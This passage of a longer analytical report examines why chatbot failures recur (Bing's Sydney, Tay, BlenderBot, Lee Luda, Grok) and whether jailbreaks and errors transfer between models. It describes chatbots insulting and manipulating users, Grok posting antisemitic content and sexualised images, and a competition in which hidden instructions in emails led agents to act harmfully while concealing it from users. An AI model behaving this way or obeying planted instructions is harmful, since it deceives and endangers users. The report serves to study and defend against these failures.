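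Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had studied the potential harms and built ways to measure them before the release. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft to move slowly. But Microsoft brought its announcement forward by a couple of weeks to counter Google's rival chatbot, sources told the journalist Tom Warren (*Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*).

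Within days, the chatbot was insulting users. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, similarly argued that the company couldn't improve a product like Bing's chat "solely in the lab". It reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking to. The company also hadn't fully envisioned that people would use the chat for "social entertainment".

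Tests with short sessions could easily miss hostile replies that occur mostly in long chats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a hostile reply is 1 in 10,000 for each of the first 14 questions and 1 in 100 for each later question. A 5-question session then has a 0.05% chance of producing a hostile reply, while a 30-question session has about a 15% chance. User ratings could also miss the problem. Microsoft reported that 71% of users gave the answers a thumbs-up, but a failure concentrated in a few very long chats would barely change that figure.

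Microsoft soon limited users to 5 questions per session, which in the example would make hostile replies 300 times rarer than in sessions of 30. But a developer's own testers could hold long sessions without the public, if they thought to talk to a search engine for that long. In the example, 20 sessions of 30 questions each would give them a 96% chance of seeing at least one hostile reply.

### The complaint from India

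Microsoft had received a report of the same behaviour before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report the bot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *You are irrelevant and doomed*). *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another of the bot's replies from the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior."

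Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis reports that the customer service representative who answered didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. Mollman could not confirm that the bot's replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange. But the replies closely resemble what users saw in February, and Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a bot called Sydney in India.

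Microsoft replied that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It said lessons from those tests had helped inform its work on the new Bing.

The bot that Gupta used may not have been so old. Warren's sources say that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, and OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft that summer. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to OpenAI that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without a safety board's approval, and that Microsoft first denied this and then admitted it. (Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates the admission to 2026, but the letter describing it is from August 2024.) Microsoft says that it and OpenAI had set up a joint board in 2021 to review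 models before release.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account of the Indian test in court. She said that the model did not pose a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents. None of these accounts establishes which model produced the replies to Gupta, but the timing makes it quite possible that it was an early version of the one Microsoft launched in February.

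Accounts also conflict on whether Microsoft had applied the lesson. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. According to Matsakis, he later conceded that his team seemed to have missed a few. But Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such replies, some of which dated back to November. If Parakhin's team never saw the complaint, Microsoft overlooked evidence from its own users. If Bloomberg is right, Microsoft knew about the problem, but its fixes didn't work well enough. Both could be true if different teams were involved.

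In either case, Microsoft had received a clear example of this kind of failure more than two months before the launch, so the launch did not reveal a new one. It did show more about when the failure occurred and how people would use the product, and it showed that Microsoft's safeguards were too weak. The complaint from India could not have shown how common the problem would be.

The complaint came from a trial with real users, so it doesn't prove Scott wrong about the lab. But it suggests that a smaller trial could reveal the problem before Microsoft invited people in 169 countries to try the product.

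The forum post was a warning that Microsoft could reasonably have missed. It was one thread on a large company's support site, and people drew attention to it only after they had seen the same behaviour elsewhere. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened it, so an employee might have dismissed the replies as provoked. But Microsoft later said that the model's habit of copying a user's tone was one cause of the trouble, so Gupta's anger was a clue to what was going wrong. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but finds it harder to excuse them for overlooking how often chatbots had misbehaved when users provoked them, which they could have learned from Tay.

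### The failures that nobody counted

| Launch | Evidence beforehand | What the developer expected | What happened | What the launch added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | XiaoIce, user studies, stress tests | Friendly chat with young Americans | Users made it post abuse within 24 hours | A specific flaw, and how hostile Twitter users would be |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, red teaming, early users | A modest research preview with known faults | A million users in five days, jailbreaks in about one | The scale of use and the interest in politics |
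| Bing Chat, 2023 | Tay, ChatGPT, trials in India | A search tool, with little social chat | Hostile replies, especially in long sessions | The role of session length, and that safeguards were too weak |

These cases can't show how well developers predict problems, because nobody has counted the problems they foresaw and prevented. Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse before it launched Tay, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse many requests. Journalists had no reason to report on an attack that didn't work. A company that foresaw 49 of 50 problems would have one public failure, the same number as a company that missed the only problem it faced.

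The complaint from India raises the same difficulty. Microsoft hasn't published how many other complaints it received during the trials, or how many of them turned out to be unimportant, so outsiders can't judge how easily it could have picked out the important one.

To measure how well it predicts problems, a developer would have to write down before a launch what it expects to go wrong and how often, then compare those predictions with what happened. The closest thing to such a forecast in these cases is OpenAI's launch-day warning that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions. The warning was correct, but "sometimes" is too vague to check against a failure rate.

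## Why do well-known failures recur in new products?

When Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the public in August 2022, it came closer to giving a forecast that people could check. In its launch announcement, Meta (2022) reported that people had flagged 0.16% of the bot's replies as rude or inappropriate. A few days later, Meta AI (2022) put the share at 0.11%, based on 70,000 public conversations. Meta had the rate about right, but the bot's offensive replies still caused a controversy over its first weekend.

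A developer may repeat a well-known failure because it never heard of the earlier case or decided that the case didn't apply. It may also have known the risk and accepted it to pursue another goal, or built safeguards that didn't work. Better public evidence would help a developer that had missed or misjudged the earlier case, but it would help much less if the developer knew the risk and launched anyway.

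### Meta expected offensive replies

Meta had clearly learned from others' chatbots. Fortune (2022) quotes Meta's warning that all such bots "are known to sometimes mimic and generate unsafe, biased, or offensive remarks", and that BlenderBot might do so despite its studies and safeguards. Before chatting, users had to accept that the bot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to promise to report such statements and not to provoke them on purpose, according to Input.

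The public figure of 0.11% comes from feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages, so it represents roughly 290 flagged replies. By the 3/*p* rule, about 2,700 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Journalists were therefore almost certain to find examples after a weekend of public use.

The true rate may have been higher, because only a quarter of participants gave feedback, and those who broke their promise not to provoke the bot had little reason to flag the result.

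Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the replies "painful" but defended the demo as necessary for building robust systems before they became products. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, describe BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on participating users' chats and feedback to improve its skills and safety. They also published the conversations, without identifying details, for other researchers.

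Training on public conversations carries the risk that ruined Tay, because some users will try to teach the bot bad behaviour. Meta knew about Tay and had prepared for this risk too, with algorithms meant to separate helpful examples from harmful ones. It accepted the remaining failures as part of the research. Meta already knew before the launch that chatbots can be offensive, but it needed users to get the training data.

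### Lee Luda and the private chats

It is harder to tell what Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, expected when it launched Lee Luda in December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In early January, people complained that it made vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

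Tay had failed in a similar way almost five years earlier, and the story had gone round the world, so Scatter Lab had probably heard of it. But Luda may have acquired its prejudices differently. Verdict reports the accusation that Scatter Lab trained Luda on 9.4 billion conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk, which it had collected from 600,000 people through two of its other apps without their permission. (That is nearly 16,000 conversations per person, so the figure probably counts single messages.)

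A bot that learns from private conversations can pick up people's prejudices even if no trolls target it. If Scatter Lab had concluded from Tay only that strangers on Twitter were dangerous, it could have thought Luda was safe. This is a guess about the company's reasoning, and the regulator's penalty does not confirm it.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports Scatter Lab's claim that its database held only separate, de-identified sentences. The company also said the model could not leak personal information because it stored what it had learned as numbers. This suggests that Scatter Lab knew about the privacy risk and judged that it did not apply, although the company was already defending itself when it made these claims.

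South Korea's data protection commission disagreed, and in April 2021 it ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. The total consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The company said it would discard the database and the model. People whose data it had used also brought a class action. A Seoul court ruled on the case in June 2025, and it is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

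A lawyer could have found this problem before Luda launched by asking whether people who used one of Scatter Lab's apps had agreed to let the company train a chatbot on their messages. Other developers could also learn from the penalty without running anything like Luda. But the commission punished the company for how it handled data, so they could learn little from it about preventing hateful replies.

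### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had more warning than any of these developers. Its chatbot Grok posts on X, the former Twitter, where Tay had failed. In May 2025 Grok had also started bringing up "white genocide" in conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and promised to monitor Grok constantly.

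On 7 July 2025, around 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated the software around Grok. The company later said the update had brought back discarded instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted posts by X users (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Over the next 16 hours, Grok published a series of antisemitic posts. Maginative reports that Grok accused a woman of "gleefully celebrating" the deaths of white children in the Texas floods.

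xAI said old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

On this account, Grok's model picked up views from the posts it was reading without itself changing, whereas Tay changed as it learned from users. A developer whose only lesson from Tay was to stop its bot from learning live would not have prevented this. Bing Chat was a closer precedent, since Microsoft had reported that it sometimes copied the user's tone.

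If xAI is right, it had already removed the dangerous instructions, and this safeguard failed when an engineering mistake put them back. But Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he complained that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok from being either too left-wing or "mechahitler". He said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If so, the update exposed a weakness already in the model.

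The other safeguards seem to have been weak. In its first response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it had now "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". An effective filter of that kind would have stopped many of the posts, regardless of the instructions.

The evidence suggests that xAI knew about the risk but protected against it weakly. Product aims may have contributed, because Musk wanted a chatbot less left-wing than its training data made it, and pushing it away from left-wing answers may have made errors in the other direction more likely. Ignorance is the least likely explanation, because the May episode had already happened on xAI's own service. The company had evidence from its own deployment as well as from other people's, and the two together were not enough to prevent the failure.

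### Grok's sexualised images

Six months later, X users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs. Reports emerged in late 2025 that the realistic images it made included women and children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those showed people who presented as women.

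This kind of misuse had happened before. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes, appeared in 2019, and fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X itself in January 2024. British law already covered sharing such images. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its existing duties to protect people from illegal content.

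In its defence, the company said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts did something unexpected, the company would "fix the bug immediately" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026). *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that X also referred journalists to a warning that its Safety account had addressed to the people prompting Grok.

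The figures from AI Forensics make the hacking explanation hard to believe, because images that people can only get by hacking a system don't usually make up half of its output. Grok's rules seem to have allowed these images. The figures come from a single week of tweets, so they don't represent everything people made with Grok, and a picture of someone in a swimsuit may be legal and harmless.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and by 15 January X had announced that it was preventing Grok from altering images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. If X could do that in ten days, it could probably have done so before the scandal.

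In the company's favour, the restriction proved hard to apply completely. Taylor Wessing cites reports that it covered the Grok account's public posts but not the Grok assistant within X, and that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear that morning.

xAI's product aims explain the Grok case better than ignorance of the risk or a broken safeguard. This is an inference from what Grok allowed and how fast X restricted it, since no public document shows xAI weighing the risk beforehand. If the inference is right, more evidence about other companies' image tools would have made little difference.

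### What railways, banks and rocket makers learned

All four cases were failures, so they can't show what helps companies learn from one another. Researchers who study organisations have more evidence, because some industries have recorded their failures for decades.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed what accidents cost the largest US freight railways between 1975 and 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it was aiming for. Railways benefited more from their own experience when the two rates were close, and more from other railways' experience when they were far apart.

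Baum and Dahlin found that railways tend to refine what they already do when their accident rate is close to their target, and to look for other ways of working when it is much higher or lower. For example, managers aiming for five accidents per million miles would tend to refine their existing methods at five and look elsewhere at nine. This suggests that an AI developer whose record looks about right is the least likely to study its competitors' failures, even if that record comes from easier conditions than its next product will face.

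Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to US freight railways over those years in a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, and found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own. But they did so largely through outsiders. Agencies investigated particular accidents and made recommendations, and regulators used patterns across the industry to write new rules. The railways learned more from recommendations than from analyses.

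*No Firm Is an Island* covers large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011 and finds that how quickly they learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored them.

How similar the other firm is also matters. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after other banks or thrifts (institutions that specialise in savings and home loans) had got into trouble. Trouble at either kind of institution helped a bank more when it happened in the bank's own local market. Kim and Miner attribute this to how easily a bank could find out what had happened and how well the lesson applied to its own business.

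Banks also learned more from other banks that nearly failed than from those that failed. This may be partly because a bank that recovers can show others what saved it. Thrifts learned as much from failures as from near-failures.

Organisations seem to be worse at learning from their own near-failures. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined orbital rocket launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. Organisations that had already failed were less likely to fail later.

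After a year, they also kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At the same yearly rates, they would have 79% and 12% left after two years.

On a 2002 flight of the space shuttle Atlantis, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate the near-failure. Insulation broke off again during the launch of Columbia in January 2003, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its seven crew members, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). NASA then commissioned a major investigation, which produced 29 recommendations.

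The banks may differ because their near-failures were easier to recognize. A bank that barely survives has clearly been in trouble, while NASA had recorded the Atlantis flight as a success. Microsoft may likewise have treated the complaint from India about Sydney as a minor problem in a trial that was otherwise going well.

Organizations can forget even the lessons of a disaster. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA hired more safety staff and gave them higher status. UT News (2016) argues that these lessons faded as the agency grew more concerned with meeting deadlines. AI companies face the same kind of pressure when they race to answer a rival's launch.

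### A flaw in the statistics

The statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure is less solid than these findings make it look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines the usual method, which tries to explain each success or failure by everything that came before:

$$\text{failure}_t = \alpha + \beta_1 S_{t-1} + \beta_2 F_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here *failureₜ* is 1 if attempt *t* fails and 0 if it succeeds, *S* and *F* count the earlier successes and failures, and *e* is chance variation. If β₂ is negative, each past failure seems to make the next one less likely, which researchers interpret as learning.

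The paper tests the method on 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, so no learning takes place. The method still produces a statistically significant estimate that each past failure cuts the risk by about 3 percentage points, three times the entire risk. Across 1,000 such datasets, it would wrongly find an effect more than 99% of the time.

The error comes from how the counts work. Attempts with the same number of past failures form a run of successes ending in one failure, after which the failure count goes up and a new run begins. Within each run, the failure always comes when the count of past successes is highest, so past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. The true risk hasn't changed over time, so the equation offsets this by making past failures appear to lower the risk.

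A method without this flaw found little evidence of learning in records of about 111,700 liver transplants in the United States. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die too.

The paper lists the 2007 railway study and the rocket study among those that use similar equations. It doesn't repeat their analyses, and it says their extra controls may reduce the problem. The 89% figure therefore deserves some doubt.

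The flaw should matter less for learning from others. It arises because a firm's failure raises its own count, but not its competitors'. But the total of other firms' accidents can only grow, so anything else that made railways safer over those 26 years, such as better brakes, could look like learning from others unless the researchers allowed for it.

### How far AI companies resemble railways

The railway studies also assume that a company wants to avoid the next accident. A railway pays for many of its own wrecks, and a failed rocket destroys its cargo, but users and bystanders bear much of the harm from a chatbot. Scatter Lab's penalty was about 12 cents for each of Luda's 750,000 users, though the company also gave up its model. Ofcom can fine a company far more, up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

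Failures also recur because people who want to misuse a chatbot can learn from the same public cases as its developer. The developer may block last year's trick and still face a new version of it. This makes failures like Grok's antisemitic posts harder to prevent than a repeat of the same mechanical fault, but it is a poor excuse for allowing requests as simple as those to undress people in photographs.

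Kim and Miner's finding about local markets is consistent with the idea that a failure is easier to learn from if it happened in a comparable system. But Tay and Grok posted on the same social network, so similarity isn't enough to keep a failure from recurring.

Outsiders also need to know what caused a failure. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study: Businesses can benefit from failure* (2000) describes how Anne Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in the histories of 33 industries. It warns companies that others may disguise their failures, and that an industry may abandon a practice it has wrongly blamed for a failure.

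After Grok posted antisemitic messages, other developers were given conflicting explanations of the cause. xAI's apology pointed to old instructions, which would mean developers should check their own systems for them, but Musk's later comments pointed to training data, which would mean they should clean theirs. US railways could use an outside agency's findings on what caused an accident, whereas xAI investigated itself.

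Other developers may learn more from Ofcom's inquiry into Grok's images, because Ofcom has said it wants answers about what went wrong and how X is fixing it. But Ofcom is investigating whether X broke the law, which is a narrower question than why Grok's safeguards allowed the images. In February 2026 Ofcom also explained the limits of the Online Safety Act's coverage of AI chatbots.

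## Do different developers' models share the same weaknesses?

Even if Ofcom establishes exactly why Grok undressed people in photographs, other developers will still have to find out whether their own models would do the same. In the earlier formula, *f* is the chance that a model fails on a given kind of request. If one company's model fails on a request, how likely is another company's to fail on it too?

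Two models can fail on the same requests even if they have nothing in common, because some requests are harder to handle than others. Suppose half of all risky requests are easy and no model fails on them, while every model fails on the hard half 40% of the time. Each model then fails on 20% of risky requests. But if model A has failed on a request, that request must be hard, so model B has a 40% chance of failing on it, twice its average rate.

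### Attacks that work on several models

Some of the most detailed evidence on attacks comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people attacked 13 models working as agents, meaning that the models could use tools, write code or operate a computer. Participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email, and tried to make it do something harmful without revealing this in its final reply. The user is therefore the victim rather than the attacker. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

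The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, or slightly fewer on those that can't process images. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The results also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken:

| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
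| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

A developer with a weakly protected model should therefore take it very seriously when a well-protected one fails, but a developer with a well-protected model learns much less from an attack on a weak one. Even the 2.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 slightly overstates transfer, because the collection included 44 attacks that had broken that model. About 67 attacks succeeded, and at least 22 of them came from those 44, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 worked, or 1.7%.

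Models from the same developer may share more weaknesses. Apart from attacks that had already broken Claude Opus 4.5, only those that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also among the hardest models to break, so the attacks that broke it may simply have been better. Models from one developer can also differ a lot. For example, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

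Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. One person, for example, submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together broke nine models and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If someone perfects an attack on weak models before using it to break Claude Opus 4.5, the attack will already work on the weak models. The 44–81% may therefore overstate how many weaknesses the models share.

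This is less of a flaw for a developer than for a scientist, though. Real attackers also adapt what has worked elsewhere, so a measure that includes some adaptation may predict their success better than one that excludes it. The bigger difference from real life is that participants, unlike most real attackers, could read the agent's conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action to aim for.

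### Strong attacks and similar models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied when an attack transfers between models by giving the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and another model scored every answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

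In the study, a jailbreak's strength was its average score over ten answers, and it counted as a success if the best of the ten reached 0.5. A prompt that scored 0.9 once and 0 nine times would therefore count as a success, even though its strength would be only 0.09.

Researchers measured how similar two models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to it in its internal calculations. Two models counted as similar if they tended to group the same prompts together.

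The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, and it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones too. The researchers also made three pairs of models more alike by training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks then transferred better in all three pairs, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer.

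A developer will often lack both of these measurements for a rival's failure. A screenshot in a news story shows that a jailbreak worked once, but not how strong the jailbreak is. Measuring similarity requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their competitors. But if the companion company from the earlier example uses an open-weight model, it can measure how similar that model is to other open-weight models.

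Transfer rates also vary widely with the type of attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attack methods in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research. They prepared prompts on four models and tried them on three others. The best method succeeded 43% of the time on average and the worst less than 4%. All three targets were fairly small open-weight models, so these averages may not hold for the leading commercial products.

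In a separate test on ten models, one method succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-v3 but never on three of the others. Its success rate on two Alibaba models was 0% for Qwen2.5-Max and 95% for Qwen3-235B. An average over many models would have been far from the actual success rate for almost every one of them.

Xu and colleagues found that some methods worked better on the new models than on the ones they had used to prepare the prompts. They suggest that a prompt that fails against a well-protected model can still get past a weaker one, which fits the pattern in the competition.

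*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks can transfer poorly because attackers fit their prompts too closely to the model they are working on. Participants in the agent competition worked through a web page and couldn't see inside the models. That may have made their attacks less specific to one model, and so more likely to transfer.

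### The same wrong answers

Many failures involve no attack, such as when a companion app gives a user wrong medical advice in reply to an honest question. Researchers can study this kind of failure with exam questions, because wrong answers are easy to identify.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and mostly offered ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

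Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may increasingly be the same ones.

The similarity can also be hard to see from outside. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer that chose comparable systems only by maker would have missed this pair.

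These percentages don't measure *f*, however, because they include only questions that both models got wrong. They show how alike two mistakes are, not how likely the second mistake is once the first has happened. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students could both think that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey without either having copied from the other.

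Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) pursue this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question and how tempting each wrong answer is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But the new baseline has its own problem, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement among them. As they added other companies' models, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the added models answered some of the "hard" questions correctly. The measured excess agreement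 therefore depends on both the baseline and the models included.

This matters much more for explaining why models fail together than for deciding what to test. In the example at the start of this section, difficulty alone explained why both models failed, but A's failure doubled the chance that B would fail. A developer can use that information to choose tests without knowing why the failures coincide.

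Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer to answering the question about *f*. They compared 703 pairs of models, drawn from 38 models, on ten sets of test questions. For the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum.

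The researchers estimated how alike two models were by comparing their answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. A compression program needs less space to store two texts together when they share patterns. They measured this reduction and removed the part that came only from the texts using the same characters equally often.

Shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models to 0.086 among the least similar, so even very different models failed together more than chance would predict. Similarity in the meaning of the answers alone did not predict shared failure, which was about 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart.

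The link is fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests but statistically significant on only four. The chance baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it uses each model's overall error rate rather than the difficulty of each question, so hard questions may still explain some of the shared failure.

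Unlike the measure Angell, Brinkmann and He used, this one requires only a model's published answers, so a developer could apply it to a competitor's product. But Tieman and Markou tested it on exam-style questions and puzzles, and nobody has shown that it predicts shared failures on harmful requests.

### The same tests on different products

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, tested ten popular chatbots with the same 18 scenarios. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who were planning school shootings, political assassinations and other violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They gave the chatbots clues to what they intended and didn't use jailbreaks to disguise their requests.

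Eight of the ten products helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. A developer that had seen Meta AI fail could have correctly expected the same kind of failure in most of the other products, though Claude failed less often.

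Unlike the other products, Character.AI also encouraged violence, in seven instances according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. Most of the others helped with plans without urging the user to carry them out. A company building a companion app would have learned about this from a product with similar characters, but not from a general assistant. Replika, the other companion app in the test, was among the eight that usually helped.

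The CCDH tested whole products, so the results reflect each company's instructions and filters as well as its model. The results also went out of date quickly. After the test, Meta said it had applied a fix, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's safety features, and Google and OpenAI said they were now using newer models.

Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to comparing the models themselves in early summer 2025, when each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic ran its tests with some of the models' external safeguards switched off. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*).

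In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when the simulated user wanted help with misuse (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

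In these tests, the type of model mattered more than the company that made it. The agent competition weakly supports this, because 35% of the attacks worked on the Chinese model Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% on its reasoning version. That gap is much smaller than the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

The exchange also shows that tests can be useful outside the company that wrote them, since Anthropic's in-house tests exposed problems in OpenAI's models. But the failure rates soon became outdated. When OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results in August, it had already launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

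### What a rival's failure justifies

A rival's failure is a good reason for a developer to test its own model for the same problem, even if the two models have little in common. Suppose the companion company collects public jailbreaks, and only 1% of them work on its model. By the 3/*p* rule, testing 300 of them would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The collection has to be varied, though, because 300 versions of the same trick may all fail for the same reason.

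A developer should also try each attack several times. In the agent competition, attacks on Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the model they had originally broken, but many failed on the second attempt. If an attack works half the time, trying it five times instead of once raises the chance of seeing it succeed from 50% to 97%.

Failing to reproduce a rival's problem is much weaker evidence. If none of the 300 jailbreaks works, the company can conclude that fewer than about 1% of similar ones would work unmodified on its model. It has learned little about whether a determined user could adapt them to work, so its testers should try to adapt them too.

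A rival's failure rate is a poor substitute for the company's own, even if both products use the same model, but it can help the company decide what to test first. If a better-protected product often fails on a kind of request, the company should assume, until its tests show otherwise, that its own app will fail on it too.

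## What do public reports miss about misuse, and what do a developer's own logs miss?

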